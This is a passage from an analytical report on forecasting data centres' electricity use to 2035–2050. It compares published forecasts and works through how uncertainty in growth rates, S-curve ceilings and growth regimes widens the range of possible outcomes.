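They then varied how strongly demand responds to prices and incomes. Changing the price elasticity from −0.2 to −1.2 altered electricity use by no more than 5%. Changing the income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for AI rises when income rises 1%, had a much larger effect. Kim and colleagues took a range of 1.6 to 2.0 from studies of comparable services and described values up to 2.5 as more aggressive, so their baseline of 2.5 already assumes a strong response.

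Raising the elasticity to 3.5 increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%, to roughly 2,100 TWh. The elasticity alone cannot easily explain so large an increase. Adding 1 to an income elasticity raises demand by the same percentage as income grows, which is only about 70% between 2023 and 2050 for an economy growing 2% a year. Other parts of the model may add to the effect, or the published figure may mean 150% of the baseline, which is an increase of 50%.

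The quantities of computation in the model are also doubtful. Its baseline uses 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, which Kim and colleagues obtained by doubling a figure from the literature to match observed electricity use. At that efficiency, 420 TWh would be enough for about 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 2030. The New Carlisle data centre alone, running at a third of its chips' maximum speed, could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁸ 8-bit operations a year. The model's operations may have a different precision, but that would hardly explain why one site comes close to the total for the whole country. The electricity figures can still be reasonable, because Kim and colleagues adjusted them to match near-term estimates, but the operation figures are better treated as an index of computation than as a literal count.

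### A forecast that rose by half

Forecasts for the 2030s can change greatly from one edition to the next. In August 2026 the research company BloombergNEF raised its forecast for US data centres by 52% for 2030 and by 83% for 2035.

The new forecast is 1.52 times the old one for 2030 and 1.83 times the old one for 2035. Growth between those years is therefore higher by a factor of 1.83 / 1.52, or 1.20, which is about 3.8% a year. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the revision for 2035 was already present in 2030, and the rest comes from faster growth after 2030. If the extra growth continued to 2050, the new forecast for that year would be 3.2 times the old one.

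The IEA's projection for the world in 2030 rose by only 5 TWh between its 2025 and 2026 reports. If it had raised its US figures by 52%, and the United States had 46% of the total, its world projection would have risen by about 24%, to almost 1,180 TWh. The agency said it kept the projection low despite booming investment because of bottlenecks. BloombergNEF revised its forecast four months after the IEA's update, so the two may also have used different information.

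### Why utilities' forecasts may be too high

Electric utilities base many of their forecasts on requests from developers who want to connect new data centres, but developers will not build all of them. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand, according to 金融界.

A developer who wants one site often applies to several utilities and builds wherever it can get power first. Suppose a developer needs 1 GW and applies to four utilities. If each utility gives the project a 50% chance, their forecasts together include 2 GW for a project that will use at most 1 GW. Each utility may think it has been cautious, because it cannot see the other three applications. Some applicants are speculators with no customers or chips, who hope to sell a site once it has a grid connection.

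Chip supply limits how many projects can go ahead at once. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Planners can therefore check the total of all utilities' forecasts against the number of chips that manufacturers expect to make. A single utility cannot do this check with only its own applications.

Expected investment provides a similar check. The IEA estimates that cutting-edge AI data centres cost $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including the computing equipment. It expects investors to spend roughly $4 trillion by 2030, which would pay for 80 to 100 GW at that price. The forecast increase of 465 TWh in annual use is an average of 53 GW, so the two projections are consistent if new sites draw between half and two-thirds of their capacity on average. Any further 100 GW in utilities' forecasts would cost another $4–5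 trillion.

Some data centres will also generate their own power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of gas-fired generation at data centres may be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. Developers have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site needs, so that capacity could serve roughly 9 to 21 GW of demand. A utility that counted these sites as customers would overestimate the load on its grid, even if it forecast their electricity use correctly.

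Developers may not build these gas plants either. Satellite images show that they have started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the US projects.

### Why they may be too low

Connection requests cover only projects that developers have already proposed. A list drawn up in 2026 will contain many sites planned for 2028, including duplicates and some that nobody will build, but few of the sites that will open in 2035. A utility using this list could therefore forecast too much demand for the next three years and too little for the next ten.

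The companies buying the equipment can also afford to build more than speculators could. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise another 75% in 2026. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. If manufacturers expand to fill these orders, data centres will be easier to build in the early 2030s, when growth slows in the IEA's base case.

Past errors are of limited help in choosing between the two arguments. US utilities' forecasts were mostly too high between 2009 and 2023, which includes the years when data centres' consumption was almost flat. Forecasters who learned in those years to discount high figures could now discount them too much. But many utilities are forecasting from a record number of applications, and the number of applications can grow much faster than the number of sites developers eventually build.

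The two errors also have different consequences. A utility that builds too much may have to charge its other customers for unused plants and lines, while one that builds too little delays data centres and may face shortages. Regulators can reduce the risk to other customers by requiring developers to pay deposits or commit to minimum payments, which also discourages duplicate applications. These commitments are better evidence of demand than applications, but usually only for the years the contract covers.

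### The forecasts compared

The table shows each forecast's starting level and growth. The 2035 and 2050 figures for Nachtrieb and Smith come from applying their log growth rate of 0.15 to the IEA's 415 TWh. The last two rows are simple extensions of the IEA's base case, included for comparison.

| Forecast | Coverage | Starting level | Growth | 2035, TWh | 2050, TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA base case | World, all data centres | 415 TWh in 2024 | 14.7% a year to 2030, then 5% | 1,200 (700–1,700) | – |
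| Fan and colleagues, middle pathway | World, all data centres | IEA's figures for 2030 | About 5% a year on average after 2030 | close to the IEA's | 2,500 (770–4,300) |
| Nachtrieb and Smith | World, all data centres, labelled as AI | 1.5% of world electricity in 2024 | Constant, about 16% a year | 2,200 | 20,500 |
| Kim and colleagues, baseline | United States, labelled as AI | 420 TWh in 2030 | About 3.5% a year after 2030 | – | 830 |
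| Kim and colleagues, income elasticity of 3.5 | United States, labelled as AI | – | Demand rises faster with income | – | about 2,100 |
| Linear extension of 2024–2030 | World, all data centres | 945 TWh in 2030 | 88 TWh a year | 1,390 | 2,710 |
| Exponential extension of 2024–2030 | World, all data centres | 945 TWh in 2030 | 14.7% a year | 1,880 | 14,700 |

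## How uncertainty about a growth rate compounds over twenty years

Nobody can know how fast data centres' electricity use will grow after 2030, but forecasters can estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate and calculate the resulting range of totals. Over twenty years, that range becomes much wider if the average growth rate is itself uncertain than if growth only varies from year to year around a known average. This is because an error in the average repeats every year, while yearly variations partly cancel out.

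### Yearly shocks and an unknown rate

Log growth rates add up from year to year, so after T years

ln E(T) = ln E₀ + g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T

where g₁ is the log growth rate in the first year, g₂ in the second, and so on.

Suppose that a forecaster knows the long-run average rate, but that a random shock, such as a recession or a popular new product, moves each year's growth above or below it. The standard deviation of the shocks, σ, measures their typical size. If the shocks are independent, so that this year's gives no clue to next year's, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. The variance of ln E(T) is then Tσ², and its standard deviation is

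σ√T

Now suppose that growth is the same every year but the forecaster does not know the rate. Let s be the standard deviation of the possible rates. An error of 0.01 in the rate puts ln E wrong by 0.01 after one year, 0.02 after two and 0.20 after twenty. Nothing cancels, so the standard deviation of ln E(T) is

sT

Most forecasts face both yearly shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate. If the two are independent, their variances after T years add to σ²T + s²T², where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and s is that of the rate estimate. The second term grows faster, so a small uncertainty about the rate eventually matters more than large yearly shocks. With shocks of 5 percentage points and an uncertainty of 1 point, the two terms are equal after 25 years.

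### The range for 2045

Take the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, a mean log growth rate of 0.09 a year and a standard deviation of 5 points (0.05). These inputs are illustrative. The median for 2045, which consumption is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, is

485 × e^(0.09 × 20) ≈ 2,900 TWh

If the 5-point standard deviation comes from independent yearly shocks, the standard deviation of ln E after twenty years is 0.05 × √20, or about 0.22. If it reflects uncertainty about a constant rate, the standard deviation of ln E is 0.05 × 20, or 1.0. In a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle. The 90% interval for E therefore runs from the median divided by a factor to the median multiplied by the same factor. That factor is e^(1.645 × 0.22), or about 1.4, for yearly shocks and e^(1.645 × 1.0), or about 5.2, for an unknown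 constant rate.

| Year | Median, TWh | 90% interval with independent shocks | 90% interval with an unknown rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 760 | 630–910 | 500–1,150 |
| 2035 | 1,190 | 920–1,550 | 520–2,700 |
| 2045 | 2,900 | 2,000–4,200 | 570–15,200 |

By 2045 the top of the interval is about twice the bottom if the shocks are independent, but 27 times the bottom if the growth rate is unknown. The wider interval runs from 570 TWh, only 17% more than data centres used in 2025, to 15,200 TWh, more than half the electricity the whole world used that year.

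With a standard deviation of 5 points, the log growth rate has a 90% chance of falling between 0.008 and 0.172. That range runs from almost no growth to twenty years of growth slightly faster than 2025's (a log rate of 0.157).

The IEA's range for 2035, from 700 to 1,700 TWh, is narrower, though its base case almost matches the median in the table. If treated as a 90% interval, that range implies an uncertainty of about 2.7 percentage points in the average growth rate from 2025.

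### Growth rates that last several years

Growth rates usually last longer than a year but less than twenty. Suppose that each rate lasts k years and that the next one is independent of it. Each period then contributes a standard deviation of sk, and there are T/k periods, so the standard deviation of ln E(T) is

√(T/k) × sk = s√(kT)

This reduces to the formula for independent shocks when k = 1 and to the formula for an unknown constant rate when k = T. The table uses the same inputs as before.

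| How long each growth rate lasts | Standard deviation of ln E in 2045 | 90% interval for 2045, TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.22 | 2,000–4,200 |
| 5 years | 0.50 | 1,300–6,700 |
| 10 years | 0.71 | 900–9,400 |
| 20 years | 1.00 | 570–15,200 |

The IEA's history of data centres shows slow growth from 2005 to 2015 and faster growth from 2015 to 2024, a pattern closest to the ten-year row. This is weak evidence about how long the next rate will last, because it covers only two periods and the agency chose the dividing year after seeing the data.

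### Why the mean exceeds the median

The mean is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When the growth rate is unknown, the mean for 2045 is about 4,800 TWh, well above the median of 2,900 TWh.

Equal errors in the growth rate have unequal effects on the total. A log growth rate 5 percentage points above the central one leads to about 8,000 TWh in 2045, which is 5,000 above the median of 3,000. A rate 5 points below leads to about 1,100 TWh, only 1,900 below the median. The average of the two totals is about 4,500 TWh.

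When ln E follows a normal distribution, E follows a lognormal one, and

mean = median × e^(v/2)

where v is the variance of ln E. With an unknown rate v is 1.0 after twenty years, so the mean is 1.65 times the median. With independent shocks v is only 0.05, and the mean is about 3,000 TWh, barely above the median.

The longer the forecast period, the more the mean depends on the cases with the fastest growth. The table continues the example with an unknown rate.

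| Years ahead | Median, TWh | Mean, TWh | Share of the mean from the fastest-growing tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 760 | 780 | 15% |
| 10 | 1,190 | 1,350 | 22% |
| 20 | 2,900 | 4,800 | 39% |
| 40 | 17,750 | 131,000 | 76% |

After forty years, the mean is more than four times the world's electricity use in 2025, although consumption would exceed it in only about one case in six. To get a meaningful mean that far ahead, a forecaster has to decide how high consumption could go.

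Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the purpose. A company estimating its average fuel bill across all possible futures needs the mean, because the futures with high consumption also have the highest bills. But a small change in the assumed spread of growth rates can change the mean a great deal, while hardly affecting the median.

### Weitzman's argument about discount rates

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman applied the same mathematics to discount rates, the percentages by which future costs and benefits are reduced for each year of delay. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit of $1,000 in 100 years is worth about $370 today at 1% and about $1 at 7%. The average of these two values is about $185. A single rate of 1.7% would give the same result, although the two rates average 4%.

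Over twenty years the equivalent single discount rate is 3.1%, and over longer periods it falls towards the lower rate of 1%. It falls because the higher rate makes distant benefits almost worthless, so nearly all of their average value comes from the lower rate. Weitzman concluded that economists should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate they consider possible.

When a growth rate is uncertain, the highest possible rate has more effect on the mean outcome as the period gets longer. If the log growth rate is equally likely to be 0.04 or 0.14 a year, the mean outcome grows at an average log rate of 0.096 a year over five years, 0.112 over twenty and 0.126 over fifty, and the rate approaches 0.14 over longer periods. All of these are above 0.09, the average of the two possible rates.

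Both results depend on an unknown growth rate that persists from year to year. If growth instead varied independently each year, the mean would grow at the same rate over any horizon. Under this argument, volatility alone therefore does not justify a higher average forecast.

### Estimating the rate from past growth

So far the uncertainty about the rate has been an assumption. If the long-run average never changes, a forecaster can estimate it from past growth. With m years of data and independent shocks, the standard deviation of the estimate is σ/√m. Using this for s in the combined formula gives a variance of

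σ²(T + T²/m)

For a twenty-year forecast from twenty years of data, the two terms in brackets are equal. The 90% interval for 2045 then widens from 2,000–4,200 TWh to about 1,700–4,900 TWh. With only five years of data, it would be about 1,300–6,700 TWh, and even wider if the forecaster also had to estimate σ from those five years.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this formula on the costs of 53 technologies. They used a random walk with drift, in which each year's change in the log of cost is a fixed trend plus a random shock, and every shock has a lasting effect. Forecasters often fit a straight line on a logarithmic chart instead and treat departures from it as temporary, which leaves out the accumulation of shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

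For each past year with enough data, the researchers estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. The predicted errors matched the actual ones once the model let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year's change. With twenty years of data, the same adjustment would widen the interval for 2045 to about 1,450–5,900 TWh.

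Using more past data, up to sixteen years, reduced the errors roughly as the model predicted. This suggests the technologies' trends were fairly stable, because old data would have helped less if the trends had changed often.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The cost of a transistor fell at an average log rate of 0.50 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Under Farmer and Lafond's adjusted formula, the median twenty-year forecast from that record would be a 22,000-fold fall in cost, with a 90% interval extending about twentyfold on either side.

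These results may not apply to data centres' electricity use, because they concern costs, and 39 of the 53 technologies were chemicals or metals while only four were electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that had not clearly become cheaper, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would continue, so leaving these technologies out may make trends look more reliable than they were.

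The data include some abrupt changes of trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model these separately, but the changes affected the measured errors, so the intervals can allow for changes of about the usual size and frequency. The intervals fail when a larger change comes, as it did for US utilities in 1973.

Agreement between two methods may not make a forecast much more reliable. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from time trends with forecasts from experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to the total amount produced so far. The two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

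### Using a forecaster's past errors

Another approach is to measure how wrong earlier forecasts were and put a range of that size around a new one. *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) did this for 18 quantities in the *Annual Energy Outlook*, the US Energy Information Administration's yearly forecast, using editions from 1982 to 2016. The method needs no model of growth, but it assumes that future errors will resemble past ones.

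For total US electricity sales, the errors had these standard deviations:

| Years ahead | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 8.0% |
| 12 | 9.0% |

An error of 1.5% after one year would grow to 4.7% after ten if errors came only from independent shocks, and to 15% if they came only from a wrong constant rate. The actual error after ten years was 8.0%, between the two, so some of the errors lasted but many partly cancelled.

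Suppose the agency forecasts sales of 5,000 TWh ten years ahead. The table gives a standard deviation of 8.0% for that horizon, so the 90% interval is about 4,400 to 5,800 TWh. The interval extends further above the forecast than below it because Kaack and colleagues measured each error as a percentage of the actual value.

They tested several versions of the method on editions from 2003 to 2014, except 2009, using only errors from before each forecast. A normal distribution based on past errors worked best for nine of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales. The agency's own high and low scenarios did much worse, and the range between them contained only 14% of the actual values on average.

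The agency did not design its scenarios as probability ranges, and most of them changed only one or two assumptions at a time. But many readers treat the highest and lowest scenarios as the limits of what is likely. Readers should be equally careful not to treat the IEA's cases for data centres as limits, though the 14% figure comes from a different agency and concerns different quantities.

Correcting for past bias usually made the forecasts worse, because forecasts that had been too low for years did not necessarily stay too low. For electricity sales, the most accurate forecast in the test period was no change, because sales had stopped growing. Its accuracy then would not have helped anyone foresee the later rise in demand from data centres.

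The method needs a long record, and even this one was short. Kaack and colleagues had 31 errors for forecasts one year ahead but only 19 for forecasts twelve years ahead, the longest horizon they measured. Extending their twelve-year figure to twenty years gives a standard deviation of 12% if the error grows with √T and 15% if it grows with T. The record also starts in 1982, so it leaves out the largest errors of the 1970s.

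The difficulty is greater for data centres because nobody has decades of comparable forecasts to check. Errors in forecasts of total electricity sales are a poor substitute, since mistakes about homes, factories and offices partly offset one another. The EPA's 2007 forecast for data centres was at least 45% too high after five years, about ten times the typical five-year error for total sales.

### When the average rate drifts

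A long record does not help much if the average growth rate itself changes. Suppose the rate rises or falls at random by about 1 point each year, and each change is permanent. A change in the first year affects growth in all twenty years, while a change in the last year affects only one. The standard deviation of ln E after twenty years is then 0.54, and the 90% interval for 2045 is about 1,200 to 7,100 TWh. This interval is far wider than the one for independent shocks, although the yearly changes are only a fifth as large.

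In *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (2016), Müller and Watson developed a method for forecasting average growth without assuming how long changes last. They reduce each record to its average and twelve numbers that describe its slow movements, ignoring quick fluctuations. They consider many possibilities, from shocks that soon fade to changes that are permanent, and weight each by how well it fits the data. They also widen some forecast intervals to keep them reliable even if changes last longer than the data suggest.

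Before this widening, the 90% interval for average yearly growth in US economic output per person narrows from 0.3–3.7% over ten years to 0.9–2.7% over 75 years, because good and bad years partly cancel. For US population growth, the interval widens from 0.4–1.2% over ten years to 0.0–1.6% over 75, because birth rates and immigration change slowly and the changes last.

Müller and Watson tested the method on financial data, which provide many more periods than economic statistics do. They took 260 days of interest rates, forecast the average for the next 130 days, and repeated this through the record from 1954 to 2014. Intervals that ignored lasting changes were meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time but did so only 24% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 73% of the time, or 85% after widening. For stock returns, which have little persistence, the intervals that ignored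 lasting changes contained 88% of outcomes, close to the intended 90%.

The growth rate of data centres' electricity use looks more like an interest rate than a stock return, because it has stayed low or high for years at a time. But twenty or so yearly figures are too few to apply Müller and Watson's method with much confidence. They mostly used 65 years or more of economic data, and in their tests the forecast period was only half as long as the record.

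Their method can also fail when the size of the shocks changes. Growth in US output per person was more than three times as volatile from 1901 to 1946 as it was afterwards. A forecast that used only the earlier data and assumed that shocks soon fade would have given a 67% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth from 1947 to 1992. With the volatility seen after 1946, the interval would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Actual growth averaged 2.1%. The wider interval included that figure but would have been of little use to a planner.

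An interval can also be about right by accident. The Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress, published an 80% interval for growth over 75 years that nearly matched Müller and Watson's because two mistakes roughly cancelled. It ignored uncertainty about the average growth rate, which made the interval too narrow, and it ignored a tendency for slow periods to follow fast ones, which made the interval too wide.

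### Uncertainty over a century

Over very long periods, even a small uncertainty about the average growth rate produces a huge range of outcomes. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, used a survey of experts and statistical methods to estimate growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100. Their median estimate was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They considered growth substantially more uncertain than existing forecasts implied.

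If average growth follows a normal distribution, median output per person in 2100 would be about 6.5 times the 2010 level, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 32 times. The standard deviation of the log level is about 1.0, nearly the same as in the data centre example. An uncertainty of 1.1 percentage points over ninety years therefore spreads the outcomes about as widely as 5 points over twenty.

Surveys can include knowledge that is missing from past data, such as plans for new technology. But experts often rely on the same information or follow one another, and some have an interest in the outcome. Farmer and Lafond cite US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. If experts share a mistaken belief, a survey of them will give an interval that is too narrow, however many take part.

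More data does not remove the problem either. *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2022) combined more than a century of records from many countries. This gave narrower intervals than studying each country alone, but the range of possible growth over the next hundred years was still very wide. *The Social Cost of Carbon*, which estimates the damage from carbon emissions, used an earlier version of these projections and restricted the most extreme growth rates. Without some restriction, a few cases of very fast growth can dominate an average, as in the forty-year example for data centres.

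### How much forecasters disagree about data centres

Published forecasts give a rough spread for data centre growth rates. Manickaraj, Baek and colleagues collected 15 growth rates for US or world data centres from agencies, consultants and other sources in *Determining Probabilistic Outcomes for Data Center Load Growth in the Southeast*. The rates range from 7% to 27% a year for 2024 to 2030. Their standard deviation is about 4.7 points in log terms, close to the 5 points in the example.

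They used these rates to forecast demand in Alabama, Georgia and the Carolinas, starting from 4.3 GW. Each of 100,000 simulations used one randomly drawn rate for 2024–2030 and another for 2030–2035. The utilities' own forecasts were higher than the vast majority of the results.

The uncertainty in a forecast for 2035 depends on how the forecaster pairs the growth rates before and after 2030. Drawing the two rates independently often pairs fast growth before 2030 with slow growth afterwards, so the errors partly cancel. The 90% interval then extends by a factor of roughly 1.7 on either side of the middle. If both rates come from the same published forecast, the factor is almost 2, because most sources that expect fast growth before 2030 also expect faster growth after it.

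The later rates are also less well founded. For eight of the 15 forecasts, Manickaraj and colleagues had no separate figure for 2030–2035, so they halved the earlier rate. The spread of about 3 percentage points for those years therefore partly reflects this halving rather than the forecasters' views.

Disagreement between forecasters is also an imperfect measure of uncertainty. The IEA supplied four of the 15 rates and the consulting firm McKinsey three, so the list contains fewer than 15 independent opinions. Some of the IEA's rates come from cases it designed to be unusually high or low, which may make the spread too wide. If the sources share data, as many earlier estimates of data centres' energy use did, the spread may be too narrow.

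## Building a twenty-year forecast that allows for breaks in the trend

Growth in data centres' electricity use has changed pace several times since 2000, so a forecast to 2045 should allow for at least one more change. One way is to fit a curve that bends towards a ceiling. Another is to draw each decade's growth rate from several possible rates. The second method suits data centres better, because a fitted curve needs data from beyond the bend and cannot allow for growth to pick up again.

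### The S-curve

An infection spreads faster and faster at first, then slows as fewer people remain who can catch it. Sales of a new product often follow the same pattern. The usual formula is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

E(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − c)))

where K is the ceiling, b is the log growth rate at the very beginning, and c is the year when E reaches half of K. At any moment the log growth rate is

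b × (1 − E/K)

When E is 5% of the ceiling, growth is still 95% of its initial rate. At half the ceiling, it has fallen by half.

Long before year c, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(b(t − c)), which stays the same if the ceiling K doubles and c moves (ln 2)/b years later. With b at 0.15, that delay is 4.6 years. A forecaster with only early data therefore cannot tell one ceiling from another twice as high that growth would approach about five years later.

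The three S-curves and the exponential below all pass through the IEA's figures of about 270 TWh in 2020 and 485 TWh in 2025.

| Ceiling, TWh | 2023 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 387 | 1,150 | 1,700 |
| 5,000 | 385 | 1,380 | 2,870 |
| 20,000 | 384 | 1,520 | 4,260 |
| None (exponential) | 384 | 1,560 | 5,050 |

The four curves stay within 4 TWh of each other from 2020 to 2025, but by 2045 the highest is three times the lowest. All of them differ from the IEA's estimate for 2023, about 360 TWh, by roughly 25 TWh.

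### How much data a ceiling needs

In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) took 16 simulated points from an S-curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When the points covered only the early part of the curve, or only the part up to its midpoint, the software found no answer. When they reached 88% of the ceiling, repeated trials gave estimates between 0.83 and 1.70. When they reached 95%, the estimates fell between 0.90 and 1.18.

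The test put early data at a disadvantage, because an error of 0.05 is several times larger than the first values on the curve. But one of Cook's readers tried a different method with 10,000 early points and estimated the growth rate accurately, but still could not determine the ceiling.

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the errors in fitting S-curves, using some 35,000 fits to simulated data. It found that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the estimated ceiling is below 20% with 90% confidence. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) later gave the confidence level as 95%.

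Data centres do not meet these conditions. The IEA's estimate of their energy use in 2022 had a range of 17% either side of the midpoint, and nobody can tell whether the data cover half of the growth curve without knowing its ceiling.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Modis compensates by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, which was within the expected error.

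### An S-curve that fitted and then failed

In 2023 US data centres used about 176 TWh, two and a half times the ceiling an analyst could have projected in 2014 by fitting an S-curve. By 2014 growth had slowed from 14% a year to 4% and then 1%. The growth rate had fallen almost in a straight line as consumption rose, as it does on a logistic curve. On the estimates published at the time, that line reaches zero growth at about 70 TWh. The S-curve seemed nearly complete, so the analyst would have had good reason to expect a small error.

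Debecker and Modis's error estimates assume that the S-curve continues to apply. Modis says a forecaster needs a reason to expect an S-curve, ideally that something is multiplying and competing for a limited resource. He also limits his forecasts to the kinds of events that occurred during the years the data cover. US data centres' energy use had levelled off by 2014 because efficiency gains roughly matched the growth in computing, not because the centres had run out of a resource. Nothing guaranteed that efficiency gains would continue to match that growth.

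Modis notes that a new S-curve often starts as the last one flattens. A forecaster could model data centres' energy use as a series of these curves, but would have to guess when the next one starts and how high it goes. Choosing a few growth rates and giving each a probability requires fewer guesses.

### A forecast from three growth regimes

This example assumes that in each decade from 2025 the log growth rate is 0.01, 0.07 or 0.15 a year, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The slow rate is close to the world rate during the plateau from 2010 to 2018, and the fast rate is close to the rate in 2025. The middle rate lies between the IEA's averages for 2005–2015 and 2015–2024. The weights are illustrative, because two decades of data contain too few growth regimes to estimate them.

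Ten years at these rates multiply consumption by 1.11, 2.01 or 4.48. Starting from 485 TWh, data centres would use about 540, 980 or 2,170 TWh in 2035. The mean of 1,170 TWh is close to the IEA's base case of 1,200, but the slow and fast results both fall outside the agency's range of 700 to 1,700.

For 2045 the forecaster also has to decide whether the first decade's rate affects the second's.

| Growth in the two decades, in either order | Use in 2045, TWh | Chance if decades are independent | Chance if the first rate continues |
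|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and slow | 590 | 6% | 25% |
| Slow and middle | 1,080 | 25% | – |
| Middle and middle | 1,970 | 25% | 50% |
| Slow and fast | 2,400 | 13% | – |
| Middle and fast | 4,380 | 25% | – |
| Fast and fast | 9,740 | 6% | 25% |

The median is about 1,970 TWh whether the two decades' growth rates are independent or the first decade's rate continues into the second, so a planner who saw only the median would not notice the difference. If the rates are independent, the mean is about 2,800 TWh and the chance of about 9,700 TWh is one in sixteen. If the first rate continues, the mean rises to 3,570 TWh and the chance to one in four.

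An intermediate assumption is that the first decade's growth rate has a 50% chance of continuing through the second, and that otherwise a new rate is drawn. The mean forecast is then 3,180 TWh, with a 16% chance of about 9,700 TWh. If each rate lasts only five years and is drawn independently, the mean falls to 2,470 TWh.

Growth in the energy use of US data centres changed pace after about 2005, 2010 and 2016, which suggests that a single growth rate is more likely to last several years than twenty. But total US electricity demand grew about 7% a year for nearly three decades before 1973, so a forecaster should also calculate the case in which one rate lasts all twenty years.

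### How the weights change the answer

The table below keeps the middle weight at 50% and moves the rest between slow and fast growth.

| Weights: slow, middle, fast | Median, independent | Mean, independent | Mean, first rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 1,080 | 1,750 | 2,190 |
| 35%, 50%, 15% | 1,970 | 2,070 | 2,650 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1,970 | 2,800 | 3,570 |
| 15%, 50%, 35% | 2,400 | 3,640 | 4,480 |

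All results are in TWh for 2045. If the two decades' growth rates are independent, moving ten percentage points of weight from slow to fast growth raises the mean by 30% from its value under the original weights. If the first decade's rate continues into the second, each point moved adds about 91 TWh to the mean.

The median jumps from 1,080 to 1,970 TWh between the first two rows because the model can produce only six totals. Adding random yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points fills the gaps between those totals and changes the four medians to about 1,330, 1,580, 2,100 and 2,840 TWh.

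### Where a ceiling belongs

Two decades of fast growth would be difficult to finance. In 2045 alone, data centres would add about 1,360 TWh to their yearly electricity use, equivalent to a continuous draw of 155 GW. At the IEA's figure for current costs, $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, that much new capacity would cost $6–8 trillion, even if it ran at full power all year and operators replaced no old equipment. By comparison, the largest technology companies spent a little over $400 billion in 2025.

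This does not give a date when growth must stop, because costs per kilowatt may fall and companies can expand chip factories and power supplies. As with the chip industry's forecast for 2040, rising prices and longer waits for equipment would slow growth before it reached a physical limit. Koomey and Masanet note in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that shortages also become less pressing when demand grows more slowly. Such a supply limit may therefore restrain fast growth but have little effect on slow growth.

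The S-curve formula can represent this without fitting. The forecaster chooses a ceiling K from outside evidence and multiplies each regime's log growth rate by (1 − E/K).

| Ceiling, TWh | Median in 2045 | Mean, independent | Mean, first rate continues | Fast growth in both decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,970 | 2,800 | 3,570 | 9,740 |
| 20,000 | 1,830 | 2,360 | 2,730 | 6,660 |
| 10,000 | 1,710 | 2,080 | 2,270 | 5,060 |

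A ceiling of 10,000 TWh, about a third of the world's electricity use in 2025, lowers the median by 13% but nearly halves the fastest case. Deleting results above 10,000 TWh instead would have changed nothing, because the fastest path ends just below that level. Such a cut-off would let data centres grow at full speed until they had almost reached the limit.

Ceilings matter more as the forecast gets longer. Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, recommends running a detailed model only for as long as its assumptions hold, then gradually switching to a simpler one and finally to bounds set by physical principles. For data centres, a forecaster could use chip shipments until about 2030 and growth regimes after that, giving the ceiling increasing weight towards 2045 and beyond.

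### Whether to forecast that far ahead at all

Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet, who helped document the plateau, have long warned against forecasting computing's energy use far ahead. In 2021 they listed this as one of four common mistakes in studies of the internet's energy use. Masanet said such projections would not be accurate beyond a few years, although projections covering decades are common in power grid planning (Tasoff, 2021, *Internet Energy Analysis Pitfalls*). A 2020 projection by Masanet and colleagues missed the surge that followed, which supports the warning.

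Koomey and Masanet are more open to long-range work in their 2026 article. They call AI's effects on energy deeply uncertain, "especially beyond the next 5-10 years", but describe scenarios as critical tools. They want scenarios to cover the full range of uncertainty, including futures that differ greatly from what most people expect. Their position counts against relying on a single projection for 2045, but it allows planners to study several.

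In response to the earlier warning, Fan and colleagues argue that planners will make some assumption about data centres whether or not researchers supply one, because countries set climate targets for 2050 and power systems take decades to change. As an example of a useful long-range scenario, they suppose that data centres may use only 1% of the world's remaining carbon budget. To be compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C, data centres' electricity would then have to emit less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from 2030, compared with a world average of 380 grams for their electricity in 2020.

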